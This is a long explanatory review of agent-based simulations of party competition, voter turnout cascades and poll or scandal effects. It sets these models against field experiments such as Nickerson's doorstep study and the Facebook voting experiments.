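In the models described so far, the modeller sets the number of parties. In *Spatial models of political competition with endogenous political parties*, Laver and Schilperoord (2007) made that number a result of the model. A citizen who has been dissatisfied for long enough can become the leader of a new party, and a party that falls below a survival threshold disappears.

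Laver and Sergenti's program shows how this works. Each party has a fitness score, which the program updates at every election:

new fitness = *m* × old fitness + (1 − *m*) × latest vote share,

where *m* is a memory parameter. With *m* = 0.5 and a survival threshold of 10 per cent, a party with a fitness of 14 per cent that wins 8 per cent of the vote drops to 11 and survives. If it wins 8 per cent again, it drops to 9.5 and dies. New parties appear at the positions of unhappy voters, with a rule that the program draws at random. It draws from a list of 175 entries, 35 for each of five families of rules, so that no family has a head start. The fifth family is the Explorer, which tests random positions near its own during the campaign and takes the best of them into the election if it beats the old one.

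Laver and Schilperoord found that parties come and go even when none of them ever changes its platform. A lower survival threshold left citizens less dissatisfied on average. They also found that the rule that won party leaders the most votes left citizens less happy than other rules did, which they call a paradox. The arithmetic with the parties at 25 and 75 shows how this can happen in a simple case.

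The book *Party Competition* (Laver and Sergenti 2011) extends the model. Its party leaders can have a comfort threshold, a vote share above which they stop searching, and leaders who settle for a modest share often win more votes than leaders who never stop. The Hunter example suggests a possible reason. With a comfort threshold of 21 per cent, the Hunter would have stayed at (5, 0), where it had 225 supporters, instead of moving away. Laver and Sergenti also found that leaders who give weight to their own policy preferences often do better than leaders who attend only to voters.

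### Parties that want office

Most parties in a parliamentary system seek votes in order to enter government or influence what it does. *Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator* (Lehrer and Schumacher, 2018) therefore adds coalition bargaining to Laver and Sergenti's model.

After each election every party ranks all the governments that could form. A party's payoff is *α* times its satisfaction with the government's policy plus (1 − *α*) times its share of cabinet seats. Suppose a party rates the policy of a government it is not part of at 0.9, and could instead join one whose policy it rates at 0.7 and hold 40 per cent of the cabinet seats. With *α* = 0.5 the payoffs are 0.45 outside and 0.55 inside, so it prefers to join. With *α* = 0.9 they are 0.81 and 0.67, so it prefers to stay out. A neutral head of state proposes governments in order of their overall popularity with the parties, until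 one has the support of all its member parties and a majority in parliament. If none does, the old government carries on as a caretaker.

Lehrer and Schumacher also wrote two new rules. The Governator moves towards the position of the outgoing government, and the Satisficing Governator does so only while it is in opposition. When every party is a Governator, they all end up wherever the first stable government happened to be, which need not be near the voters. Eight Governators produced a government about three times as unrepresentative as the one eight Stickers produced.

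Aggregators produced the most representative governments as well as the most representative parliaments. The result for governments was less predictable, because a coalition's policy depends on bargaining. Governments were less representative when parties cared mainly about policy than when they cared about office.

Other rankings depended on whether parties could change rules. When all parties in a run shared one rule, Hunters came second of five for representation in parliament. When parties could replace a rule that had disappointed them, Hunters came last, and the Satisficing Governator rose from fourth to joint first. No rule came to dominate in those runs, and each had a median share of about 20 per cent of the parties. But a disappointed party drew its new rule at random from the same five, and parties that cared only about office switched as often as the program allowed. Random draws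 would produce roughly equal shares anyway, so the shares are weak evidence that the rules are equally good.

### Voters who vote tactically or stay at home

In *Still Converging?*, Clough (2008) modelled parties that have no polls and are uncertain how voters are distributed, and compared sincere with strategic voters. The parties were less likely to converge when voters were strategic. One plausible reason is that a strategic ballot is a poor guide to what the voter wants. In the example election of a hundred voters, where all of C's supporters abandoned C after the poll, a party leader who knew only the final count would conclude that nobody wanted a party in the centre.

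Many of these models assume that everyone votes. Mustillo (2026), in *Party Competition with Costly Voting*, dropped this assumption from Laver and Sergenti's model and found that the advantage of all-Aggregator systems in representing citizens shrinks as voting becomes more costly. Voters at the extremes abstain first, followed by more moderate ones. *A computational model of spatial politics*, a recent simulation in which parties maximise votes, found that abstention alone is enough to keep two parties moderately apart, because moving towards the base can bring out more supporters than it loses among floating voters. If activists strongly influence the parties, both can end up more extreme than their average voter. The convergence that Kollman and colleagues found therefore depends partly on everyone voting.

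### Voters who change their minds

The most thorough test of Laver's ranking is by Geyer and Mellacher. In their model, voters move towards like-minded voters and towards the party they support. Geyer and Mellacher simulated 620 line-ups of two to sixteen parties, 100 times each for every setting, and compared the outcomes with those for voters whose positions stay fixed.

When voters influence one another widely enough, they all gather at a single point. Aggregators follow their supporters there, Predators follow the largest party there, and the two tie. Hunters do badly because a small step in any direction usually doesn't change how many votes they get, so they would have to find the point by chance.

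When voters respond only to their own party, the Predator goes from worst to most likely to win. With the party's pull set at 0.1, a supporter closes about two thirds of the gap to her party in ten periods, and voters form tight clusters around each party. A Predator can therefore bring its supporters along when it moves to a rival's position, whereas previously it would have left them behind. Geyer and Mellacher relate this to the debate over whether mainstream parties in Europe should copy successful radical ones.

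They then added a small random change to each voter's position in every period, to represent all other influences on opinion. The Predator was no longer the best strategy in any scenario. Hunters did better because, with voters scattered, small moves again changed their vote share, and Aggregators came first in almost every scenario. Any lesson the earlier results held for mainstream parties therefore no longer applies when voters are slightly unpredictable.

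### "The modeller chose the rules"

There are countless ways to be less than perfectly rational, and a program must specify exactly one of them. In *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2005) raise this objection against Kollman and colleagues. They argue that varying the program's settings helps but cannot remove the problem.

Modellers do run their simulations over grids of settings, which can show that a finding doesn't depend on one chosen number. Geyer and Mellacher ran 110.25 million simulations over a grid of 21 strengths of social influence, 21 strengths of party pull and four widths of the circle of voters that people listen to. But a grid can't show what happens under an assumption it leaves out, and theirs left out the random changes of mind that toppled the Predator. A grid can also miss sudden changes between its points. *Candidate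 Voter Dynamics* (Borgers, Dragovic and Kirshtein, 2025) shows that candidates' behaviour can jump as a parameter changes smoothly.

Another reply is to let other people write the rules. In *A Tournament of Party Decision Rules*, Fowler and Laver (2008) invited researchers to submit strategies and ran them against one another and Laver's original four in long simulations. According to Good Authority's *A tournament of party strategies*, 16 of the 25 submissions did worse than the Sticker, which never moves. The winner, by Kevin Quinn, beat even the Hunter. A party using his rule made only tiny random moves while its vote share was above the survival threshold. When its share fell below the threshold, it moved right next to a randomly chosen successful party. Parties using the rule recognised one another by the size of their tiny moves, so they never targeted each other.

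Quinn's rule and the Predator both copy rivals, but Quinn's rule won the tournament, while the Predator is usually among the weakest rules when voters are fixed. Details that seem minor, such as whom to copy and when to stop, can matter more than the general idea of copying. Fowler and Laver warn that their conclusions depend on which rules people happened to submit.

Bendor and colleagues prove results for a whole class of search rules at once. They assume that a winning party keeps its platform and that a losing party keeps experimenting, with only weak conditions on how it does so. Suppose the table of Anna, Ben and Carla has a fourth platform, W, at (10, 10), which loses to X, Y and Z. Once any of those three has won an election, W can never win again, because the winner keeps its platform until another platform beats it. The winning platform therefore ends up in the set X, Y and Z and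 may cycle among them forever. If one platform beats all others, the governing party eventually adopts it, however the losers search, but the losing party does not settle there too. This differs from the 1992 model, in which, according to Page, both office-seeking parties converge on the median voter when there is only one issue.

### What can still be claimed

These proofs and the simulations support the modest claim that parties that know little and search locally can still find platforms that many voters like. It holds for three search procedures and, in Bendor and colleagues' version, for any rule that meets their conditions. The claim also assumes, among other things, that voters' positions stay fixed and that they nearly always vote. The rankings of strategies are much less secure, since the Predator's rank has already changed twice within one paper.

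A single model can be enough to refute a general inference. If moderate parties emerge even once from an electorate with extremist preferences, then moderate parties don't prove that voters are moderate. But a simulation without data cannot show how often the inference goes wrong in practice.

Researchers would next have to find out which rules real parties follow, and the parties' movements alone can't show this. Lehrer and Schumacher note that a party moving towards the government's position may be a Governator, or it may be a Hunter repeating a move that won votes last time. If the government's leading party is also the largest, the moving party could equally be a Predator. They suggest studying how parties reach decisions, including their internal procedures, speeches and press statements, alongside the positions they end up with. A later model of the 2012 Republican primary instead tests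 Laver's rules against data from a real contest.

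## Turnout that spreads between acquaintances

Once simulated voters can stay at home, a modeller has to explain why any of them vote. Wanting to help decide who wins is a weak reason. Suppose a million other people vote and each is equally likely to choose either of two candidates. The chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about 1 in 1,250. If voting takes $10 worth of a woman's time, it is worthwhile only if she values her candidate's victory at more than $12,500. An evenly divided electorate is also the best case. If each of the others has a 51 per cent chance of backing one particular candidate, a tie is practically impossible. Yet 84 per cent of eligible Swedes voted in the parliamentary election of 2022.

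Game theory doesn't explain why so many people vote. If everybody else stayed at home, one ballot would decide the election, so a few people should vote, but each additional voter gives the others less reason to turn out. Fowler (2005), in *Turnout in a Small World*, cites decades of surveys that suggest people instead vote more often when their friends, relatives and colleagues do. Several agent-based models build on this pattern. Their central rule, that one person's vote brings out others, is one of the few assumptions in election simulation that researchers have tested in experiments on real voters.

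### Learning from the last election

Jonathan Bendor, Daniel Diermeier and Michael Ting published an influential earlier simulation, in 2003, in which voters had no contact with one another. Each citizen has a probability of voting and an aspiration, which is the result she has come to expect. If she votes and the outcome meets her aspiration, her probability of voting rises by a fixed fraction of its distance from 1. If the outcome disappoints her, the probability falls by the same fraction of its current value. If she abstains, the changes are reversed, so a disappointed abstainer becomes more likely to vote. About half of a large simulated electorate voted, even though voting lowered a citizen's payoff.

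If the fraction *α* is one tenth, a citizen who votes with probability 0.9 moves up to 0.91 after voting in a satisfying election and down to 0.81 after voting in a disappointing one. Decreases are larger than increases when the probability is near 1, and smaller when it is near 0. If she is satisfied with probability *s* whether or not she votes, her probability *p* of voting changes on average by *α*(1 − *s*)(1 − 2*p*). This is positive when *p* is below one half and negative when it is above, so everybody drifts towards voting about half the time.

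James Fowler objected in 2006 that the simulated citizens keep switching between voting and abstaining, whereas many real people vote in nearly every election and many others in almost none. Turnout is about the same whether half the people always vote or everyone tosses a coin, so a realistic total doesn't show that the individuals are realistic. Fowler proposed a learning rule that doesn't pull people towards a middling probability of voting. His rule produced habitual voters and habitual abstainers as well as substantial turnout.

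### Copying the happier neighbours

In Fowler and Smirnov's model, citizens learn from their neighbours whether to vote. The model places 1,024 citizens on a square grid, where most have eight neighbours. After an election, a citizen's satisfaction is minus the squared distance between her position and the winning platform, less the cost of voting if she voted. She then compares the voters and abstainers in her neighbourhood, including herself, and in the next election does what the more satisfied group did.

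For example, suppose the winning platform is at 0 and voting costs 0.1. A lone voter at 0.5 has a satisfaction of −0.25 − 0.1 = −0.35. If the eight abstainers around her are at an average squared distance of 1, their average satisfaction is −1, so she votes again, and neighbours who see much the same people are likely to vote too.

Such victories for a small group are common. Positions in the model come from a standard normal distribution. The average squared distance from the centre is 1, but a few distant people push up that average, so 68 per cent of people are closer than that. A lone voter therefore does better than eight abstainers about 65 per cent of the time when voting has no cost, and 49 per cent of the time when the cost is 0.4. A lone abstainer among eight voters has the same kind of advantage, so turnout rises where it is low and falls where it is high.

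Turnout stayed between 35 and 55 per cent over thousands of elections, even with a high voting cost of 0.1, about half of what a citizen would gain from choosing the winner herself. But neighbourhoods cycled between voting and abstaining, so Fowler's complaint about fickle citizens seems to apply to his own earlier model too.

Citizens voted less when they remembered more past elections, because with longer experience they saw more clearly that the cost of voting exceeded its benefit. They also voted less when their neighbours shared their views. If nine neighbours all hold the same position, they are equally satisfied with the result, but those who voted also bore the cost of voting, so the rule leads everyone to abstain.

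### Turnout cascades

*Turnout in a Small World* uses a simpler rule, in which people copy one another's decision to vote or abstain, whether or not that decision made anyone happy. Citizens occupy a small-world network, and each starts at random as a voter or an abstainer. The program repeatedly picks two acquaintances to talk, and with a small probability one of them adopts the other's intention. The election takes place after a set number of conversations. A turnout cascade is the chain of further votes or abstentions that one person's decision sets off.

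Fowler based the settings on the Indianapolis–St. Louis Election Study, in which Robert Huckfeldt and John Sprague asked people whom they discussed politics with and then interviewed the people they named.

| Setting | Evidence | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per person | Respondents named 3.15 on average, with a limit of five | 4 |
| Conversations with each contact | Roughly one political conversation a week, over the 20 weeks between a typical primary and the election | 20 |
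| Chance of copying per conversation | Turnout correlated at 0.23 between acquaintances and 0.13 between acquaintances of acquaintances | 5 per cent |

To isolate one person's effect, Fowler ran each election twice with the same random draws, changing only whether one citizen, who never copied anyone, voted or abstained. Her effect on a neighbour in a single conversation doesn't depend on how many people vote at the start. If a share *p* of her neighbours already intend to vote and *q* is the chance of copying, talking to her raises a neighbour's chance of voting by *q*(1 − *p*) if she votes and lowers it by *qp* if she abstains, a difference of *q*.

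One agent's decision to vote raised total turnout by about four on average, counting her own vote. The most common increase was one, meaning that she had no net effect on other people's turnout, and the largest was 25. Cascades were nearly the same size in electorates of 1,000 and 100,000, so they were local. Their size was inversely proportional to the square root of the average number of steps between two people, so shortening that average from 20 steps to six would make cascades about 83 per cent larger.

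Some of those additional voters support the other side. But acquaintances tend to agree (their ideological positions had a correlation of 0.66 in the survey), so the voter's own candidate gained a net 2.4 votes, though the candidate had a net loss in 8 per cent of cases. The net gain makes voting more worthwhile but doesn't solve the puzzle. Fowler calculates that, in an electorate of a million, choosing the winner would have to be worth at least 5,000 times the cost of voting. His figure includes the effect of cascades but is still higher than the 1,250 above because it doesn't assume a dead heat.

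The two 2005 models make opposite predictions about like-minded neighbours. Such neighbours reduce turnout in Fowler and Smirnov's model, but in the cascade model they strengthen the incentive to vote, because the people a voter brings out are mostly on her side. Fowler cites a study that found higher turnout where shared interests were geographically concentrated. This favours the cascade model on this point, but it doesn't establish that copying caused the higher turnout.

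### The arithmetic of a chain

The size of a cascade depends on how many further votes each vote brings out. Call this number *r*. One vote leads to *r* others, those lead to *r*² more, and so on, so the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

With *r* = 0.3, the first vote adds 0.3 votes among the voter's acquaintances, then 0.09 among theirs, then 0.027, and so on, for a total of about 1.43 votes including the first. At *r* = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the cascade would stop only when it ran out of people to recruit. The formula assumes that every new voter is as influential as the first and has fresh acquaintances to influence. Within a close circle of friends, the chain soon reaches people who are already voting.

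| *r* | Total if the chain stops at the voter's own contacts | Total if it continues | Share of the extra votes from beyond her own contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.43 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 4 | 75% |

The last column always equals *r*, so large cascades depend mostly on people the first voter has never met. Fowler's average of four corresponds to an *r* of 0.75, which would mean that three quarters of the extra votes come from friends of friends and people further removed. An experiment that measures only the effect on direct contacts would miss those votes.

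Small errors in *r* also grow along the chain. Fowler chose the copying rate so that acquaintances in the model would resemble each other as much as those in the survey. But acquaintances may vote alike because they were already alike, so the rate may be too high. If the true *r* were half as large (0.375), a cascade would average 1.6 votes instead of four.

### Fifty-four causal stories

Fowler's model included little besides copying, whereas Ed Fieldhouse, Laurence Lessard-Phillips and Bruce Edmonds tried to include everything that social scientists had found to affect turnout. *Staged Models for Interdisciplinary Research* reports that they started from 54 "causal stories" about why people do or don't vote and designed the program so that most of them could occur in it. In the finished model, for example, the birth of a baby can lead through a chain of events to a missed election.

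The starting population consists of whole households from the 1992 British Household Panel Study, which questioned everyone in each home. Political influence spreads through conversations, mostly between partners and relatives and less often between neighbours, colleagues or parents at the same school. A person with a view on politics may start a conversation, which may raise the listener's interest. If the speaker feels a duty to vote, the listener may come to feel it too. Interest gradually fades through forgetting, but conversations never reduce it. In Fowler's model, by contrast, abstention spreads as easily as voting.

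On election day, simulated citizens with a sense of duty or a habit of voting intend to vote, and others may intend to because voting has worked out well for them before. Illness, a recent move, a lost job or a new baby can keep them at home. Those who go may take a partner or relative along. According to the Computational Model Library, the modellers set these parameters from evidence, or chose ones that evidence could in principle supply, rather than adjusting them until turnout looked right. A realistic turnout figure is therefore stronger evidence for this model than for one tuned to produce it, but the model has so many parameters that the figure still can't show which of its explanations are true.

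Edmonds, Fieldhouse and Lessard-Phillips (2016), in *Cascade or echo chamber?*, used the model to study campaigns. They varied how many people the campaign mobilised and tracked how far the extra turnout spread beyond them and how long it lasted. They concluded that cascades are smaller than earlier work had suggested. Mobilisation had longer-lasting effects through habit, political interest and party attachment, which carried over into later elections.

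One likely reason for the small cascades is that duty and habit change slowly. Since the habit takes three elections in a row to form, a single campaign can complete it only in someone who voted in the previous two. Coppock and Green (2016), in *Is Voting Habit Forming?*, found in the records of millions of real voters that a random push to vote in one election raised turnout in later ones. They also suggest that people get used to voting in particular types of election. The simulated citizens vote only in general elections, so the model cannot represent someone who always votes in those but never in mayoral elections.

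### Simplifying the model to understand it

The model was hard to explain because it was so detailed. Its designers could not clearly separate the results that emerged from those they had effectively programmed in. It also ran slowly, and some runs never finished when the number of conversations was set high. So Luis Lafuerza, Louise Dyson, Alan McKane and Edmonds treated the program as if it were a natural phenomenon and built simpler models of it until one behaved similarly.

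Their first version had no parties, children or social network, and people talked to anyone at random. It ran more than 1,000 times faster than the original, which let the researchers see that turnout tended to settle near either 80 or 20 per cent, a pattern they had missed before. People who talked about politics made others interested, who then talked as well, and this kept turnout high. When there was little talk, interest stayed low.

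Lafuerza, Dyson and colleagues (2015), in *Simplification and analysis of a model of social interaction in voting*, simplified the model further until they could analyse it with an equation. Each citizen has a political interest score that cannot fall below a personal minimum. Every conversation she hears adds one point, and each point above the minimum has about a 20 per cent chance of disappearing each year. If she hears *b* conversations a year, her score settles on average *b*/0.2 points above her minimum. Citizens with a score below 6 start no conversations. Most of those with 9 or more start about 0.8*K* a year, where the influence rate *K* sets how much people talk overall.

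Suppose *K* = 5. If everyone is interested, each citizen starts about four conversations a year and hears roughly four others, which keeps her score about 20 points above her minimum, more than enough to keep her talking. If hardly anyone is interested, a citizen may wait years to hear a conversation, so her score stays near its minimum and she says nothing. Both states sustain themselves under the same rules, and in simulations with *K* between about 4 and 9, the electorate could end up in either.

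The full model in its ordinary form showed no sudden jump in turnout, which took intermediate values at intermediate influence rates. A jump could appear once the researchers artificially added links between its citizens. When they instead put the simple model's citizens into tight household groups with a few outside links, the jump disappeared. People in such a network hear very different amounts of political talk, so they don't all become interested at once. Lafuerza and colleagues infer that sudden jumps may be uncommon in real electorates, which are also varied. This matters for campaigns because a small increase in political talk would have a very large effect on turnout near a jump but little effect far from one.

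The researchers needed the simple model to see why high and low turnout can each sustain themselves, and the detailed one to see that electorates with a realistic structure may move smoothly between them.

### Two voters behind one door

All of these models except Bendor, Diermeier and Ting's assume that turnout passes from person to person. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, tested this with canvassers who visited households with exactly two registered voters. The person who answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, an appeal to recycle. Nickerson then checked whether the other resident voted.

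People who answer the door differ from people who don't, and may be older or more often at home. The recycling appeal avoids this problem by limiting the comparison to households that answered, some of which heard about voting and the rest about recycling. Because chance decided which appeal a household heard, couples' shared tastes and circumstances couldn't explain a gap in turnout between the two groups.

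According to the reading notes on adambrown.info, the experiments took place before the September 2002 congressional primaries in Denver and Minneapolis, and the appeal raised turnout among those who answered the door by 9.8 percentage points. Nickerson found that 60 per cent of this effect, or about six points, passed to the other resident. This is good evidence for the simulated rule within a home. At that rate, one extra vote becomes 1.6 votes in total if the influence stops within the household, and 2.5 if each new voter in turn influences someone else just as strongly.

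Other evidence suggests that influence often stays within the household. Dahlgaard and colleagues' *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels*, which reports two Danish experiments, cites earlier work by Betsy Sinclair and others in which the effect of mailings spread within households but not between them. Fowler's model gives every tie the same strength, about 0.19 when an *r* of 0.75 is spread over four contacts, so it probably understates the influence of a spouse and overstates that of an ordinary acquaintance. The Fieldhouse model, in which partners talk most, comes closer to the experiments on this point.

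### Sixty-one million Facebook users

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger test, which a team that included Fowler ran on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Nearly all adult American Facebook users who logged in that day saw a banner with a reminder to vote, an "I Voted" button and the faces of friends who had clicked it. One small random group saw the banner without the faces, and another saw no banner. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

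National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook shows how ads and friends affect our voting behaviour* reports that users who saw a voting banner with their friends' faces were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no banner. The banner without faces had no detectable effect on voting. Each close friend who received the banner with faces raised a user's own chance of voting by 0.224 points, where close friends were the fifth of a user's friends with whom she interacted most. Other friends made no difference. The team estimated that the message produced 60,000 additional votes among people who saw it and 280,000 among their friends.

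The experiment shows social influence on turnout, but it does not show that one additional vote caused the next. The message itself probably spread. Someone who would have voted anyway could still click the button, post about it or mention the election to a friend, and so bring out that friend without adding a vote of her own. The ratio of 280,000 to 60,000, about 4.7, is therefore not an estimate of *r*. With an *r* above 1, each round of new voters would be larger than the last, and the chain would reach the whole electorate.

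Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, but separated the banner from the news feed notices telling users that a friend had voted. They assigned users to one, both or neither, and matched about 15 million of them to voting records in 13 states.

Users assigned to both were 0.24 percentage points more likely to vote than users assigned to neither, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Without an adjustment for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimate was 0.17 and could have been due to chance. Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a user's likelihood of voting by about 0.10 points. Users had about five close friends, so the estimated number of added votes was about twice as large among friends (180,000) as from the direct effect (90,000).

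The news feed notice is closer to Fowler's rule than the banner is, because it tells people that a friend has voted and they may do the same. Jones and colleagues estimated its direct effect at 0.10 points, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.26, so the data are consistent with either a small amount of copying or none. The notice had no detectable effect on the friends of those who saw it. Perhaps a line in a busy feed is too weak a signal and seeing a neighbour leave for the polling station would have more effect, but the experiment did not test this.

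### When a reminder keeps a partner at home

A large Swedish experiment, published in 2025, found a case in which influence had the opposite of the expected effect. Before the 2019 European Parliament election, Karl-Oskar Lindgren, Pär Nyman and Sven Oskarsson texted 250,000 randomly chosen people a reminder to vote and compared them with nearly three million others. The message raised recipients' turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. The estimated effect of each recipient on another member of the household was about 0.15 points. That is about half the direct effect, which is consistent with Nickerson's 60 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.34 and so included zero. Recipients' colleagues showed no change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as 0.1 points.

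Among household members who were unlikely to vote, having a recipient in the home reduced turnout by 0.45 points. The drop came entirely from messages sent at lunchtime, which reduced turnout by 0.9 points. The researchers suggest that the midday message led some recipients to vote early and alone, when they would otherwise have taken a reluctant partner with them on election day. They had no data on who voted early, and PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science articles, describes the explanation as speculative but plausible.

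If it is right, when a person votes matters as well as whether she votes. In Fowler's model, a citizen who already intends to vote has the same influence whenever she casts her ballot, so a reminder that only changes her day of voting would change nobody's turnout. The simulation could not produce the Swedish result. The Fieldhouse model already lets voters take relatives to the polls with them, so a modeller could add early voting and see whether such losses appear.

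### Friends of friends and secret ballots

None of these experiments has followed additional votes through a long chain of acquaintances. The Facebook team reported an effect two steps away in its 2010 experiment, but only on clicks. According to UC San Diego's announcement, friends of friends of people who saw the banner were more likely to press the "I Voted" button, which takes far less effort than voting.

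Even a very large experiment may be unable to detect an effect on friends of friends. In 2012 the banner's effect was 0.24 points on the recipient and 0.10 on each close friend. If it shrank by the same factor at the next step, it would be about 0.04 points per friend of a friend. Jones and colleagues had data on 15 million people, yet when they reshuffled the banner assignments at random, the estimated effect of a close friend typically varied between −0.09 and 0.07 through chance alone. A true effect of 0.04 would be too small to detect against that variation. The largest cascades in Fowler's model depend on several such steps. They follow from the model's copying rule, and nobody has observed them directly.

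The experiments also do not measure party choice. Researchers who rely on public records of who voted can count the additional voters but cannot tell whom they supported, because the ballot is secret. Fowler's gain of 2.4 votes for the preferred candidate therefore depends on surveys showing that acquaintances tend to agree.

That average may hide important differences between households. *All in the family* (Foos and de Rooij, 2017) reports an experiment in which a campaign's contact with one member of a household raised the other's turnout more when the two supported different parties than when they agreed, and the effect was larger still when the message was strongly partisan. This suggests that the couples talked or argued about the election rather than silently copying each other. If each supporter a campaign brings out adds 0.6 of a vote from her partner, the campaign's net gain is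 1.6 votes when the partner agrees with her and only 0.4 when the partner backs the other side.

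## Polls and scandals that reach every voter alike

In a turnout cascade, influence passes between acquaintances. Other modellers leave acquaintances out entirely or almost entirely, and study what happens when every voter receives the same news at once. Two simulations from a computer science laboratory in Grenoble take this approach to the 2017 French presidential election. Both began as student internship reports supervised by Carole Adam. François Fillon, the conservative candidate, started that campaign as the favourite and finished third, after a newspaper alleged that members of his family had held fictitious jobs.

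### Voters who follow the polls

In the simulation by Soutif and colleagues, voters start from the marks out of 100 that real people gave the eleven candidates, and they influence one another only through a shared poll. Those people took part in Voter Autrement ("voting differently"), a 2017 experiment that tested several voting methods. They also reported their official vote, so the modellers could place each candidate at the average position of their voters. At each iteration, the program moves every voter a short distance, assigns their vote to the nearest candidate and counts the ballots by plurality, with no second round.

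The modellers tried three rules for the direction a voter moves. "Liking" here means a value calculated from the voter's distance from a candidate, using either of the modellers' two formulas.

| Rule | Where the voter moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three-pragmatist | Towards her favourite among the three candidates who lead the poll | Close to the sample's official votes for those three, and no votes for anybody else |
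| Maximum expected utility | Towards the candidate with the highest product of liking and poll share | Emmanuel Macron's total nearly right, but all of Benoît Hamon's voters go to Jean-Luc Mélenchon |
| Opinion centre | Towards all candidates at once, each weighted by liking times poll share | Mélenchon's total right and Macron's too low with the formula 1/*d*; a tighter, less accurate race that never settles with the formula that includes a tolerance |

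The expected-utility rule treats a candidate's share of the poll as his probability of winning. If the poll matched the sample's official votes, Mélenchon, on the left, would have 48 per cent and Hamon, the Socialist, 17. If a voter's liking for a candidate is 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance between them, a voter 20 points from Hamon would then move towards Mélenchon if Mélenchon was no more than 56 points away. But a poll share is not a probability of winning, because a candidate who leads an accurate poll by 48 to 24 is almost certain to win a plurality vote, and one with 17 per cent has practically no chance.

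The three-pragmatist rule did best, although it cannot correctly predict the votes of the 92 people in the sample who chose one of the other eight candidates. Its results also depend heavily on who comes third. When the simulation used a false poll that put Nathalie Arthaud, a far-left candidate with three votes in the sample, ahead of Macron, Macron's voters moved to Hamon, who won. In the real first round, Fillon beat Mélenchon to third place by less than half a percentage point. The simulated polls question 100 of the 1,000 voters. That is too few to show reliably which of two candidates that close is ahead, so under this rule chance would decide which of them kept his voters and which lost them all.

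The sample did not represent French voters. Of the 839 simulated voters with an official vote for one of the candidates, 403 had chosen Mélenchon and only 18 Marine Le Pen, who came second in the actual election with 21 per cent. Soutif and colleagues therefore compared the output with the sample's own votes. This is a weak test, because those votes had fixed the candidates' positions, and the simulated voters started from marks that the same people had given. The simulated count was probably close to the official votes before any voter moved. A better test would measure whether the polls brought the count closer to those votes.

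Another problem is that the rules change the voter's opinions as well as her ballot. Someone who prefers Hamon but votes for Mélenchon because Hamon is losing still prefers Hamon. In the simulation, she moves towards Mélenchon and ends up liking him more, so she would have to move back if a later poll put Hamon ahead.

Repeating the polls made little difference to the result. Soutif and colleagues explain that most new polls confirmed the existing order, and when one did not, the next often corrected it. Feedback from polls can be much more volatile when candidates are nearly level. Weigel and colleagues imagine a centrist narrowly in third place and a fourth candidate far behind. The fourth candidate's supporters rally to the centrist, while some of the centrist's own supporters give up on her. Both groups react to the same poll without knowing what the other is doing, and the next poll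 may show the centrist in the lead.

The resulting cycles can be longer than the back-and-forth switching in the four-voter election. Weigel and colleagues construct an election with 21 voters and three candidates in which everyone starts out voting sincerely. The poll figures then repeat every three rounds and the individual ballots every six. Larger electorates can have longer cycles, and in some cycles the winner changes from round to round, so the result would depend on when the election was held.

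### The scandal model

Bouachrine and Adam (2021), in *Modelling the Impact of Scandals*, set out to model scandals too. They compared the 2017 polls with Google searches for news about the candidates. Fillon's support fell sharply when the story broke, but further coverage seemed to do little more damage. Macron, his nearest rival politically, gained most. They concluded that each voter has a threshold, since some people had abandoned Fillon at once while others only hesitated.

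In the model, voters and candidates stand in a two-dimensional space whose coordinates run from 0 to 1. Candidates stay where the modeller puts them. The program scatters the voters evenly at random, which Bouachrine and Adam justify by the upheaval in French party politics, since many voters no longer knew which parties to consider. Each voter has four traits:

- openness, the radius within which she takes notice of other voters and of candidates
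- tolerance, the level of repulsion at which she dismisses a candidate altogether
- charisma, her influence on others
- conformity, their influence on her

The program draws each trait from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, cut off at 0 and 1. It then multiplies openness and tolerance by maximum values that the user chooses.

A scandal has a potential *ρ*, which the user sets, and a candidate has a repulsion *γ*, which starts at 0. At each step,

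*ρ*′ = *ρ* − Δ*ρ*

*γ*′ = *γ* − Δ*α* + the sum of *ρ*′ over the candidate's scandals,

where Δ*ρ* is the rate at which a scandal fades and Δ*α* the rate at which voters forgive. All values stay between 0 and 1.

If a scandal has a potential of 0.5, a fading rate of 0.1 and a forgiveness rate of 0.05, its potential falls to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The candidate's repulsion climbs to 0.35, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80, then declines by 0.05 a step. A voter with a tolerance of 0.7 dismisses the candidate at the third step and accepts him again at the seventh, while one with a tolerance of 0.85 never dismisses him. If the maximum tolerance is 1, about 93 per cent of voters have a tolerance of 0.8 or less, so nearly everyone dismisses him at the peak. All voters face the same repulsion at each step and differ only in their tolerance. The candidate's support therefore dips and partly recovers, as Bouachrine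 and Adam saw in Fillon's polls. They count the resemblance in the model's favour, but they had designed the thresholds with those polls in mind.

### The printed voter equation

A voter's own movement should combine the pull of the nearest candidate she still tolerates with the influence of the voters around her. The published equation for her next position *x*′ is, in slightly simplified notation,

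*x*′ = *x* + argmin(distance from *x* to *c*) × 1/(1 + *γ*′) + *η* Σ *κ*(*x* − *y*).

Here *c* ranges over the candidates she tolerates, *γ*′ is the repulsion of the nearest one, *η* is her conformity, *y* ranges over the positions of voters within her openness radius, and *κ* is the charisma of each of those voters. The factor 1/(1 + *γ*′) reduces a tainted candidate's pull by at most half.

The equation cannot be right as written, because argmin returns a candidate rather than a step towards one. If the program used the candidate's position as the step, a voter already at the same position as a scandal-free candidate, (0.5, 0.5), would jump to the corner at (1, 1). The natural fix is to use *c* − *x*, the vector from the voter to the candidate, multiplied by some small speed.

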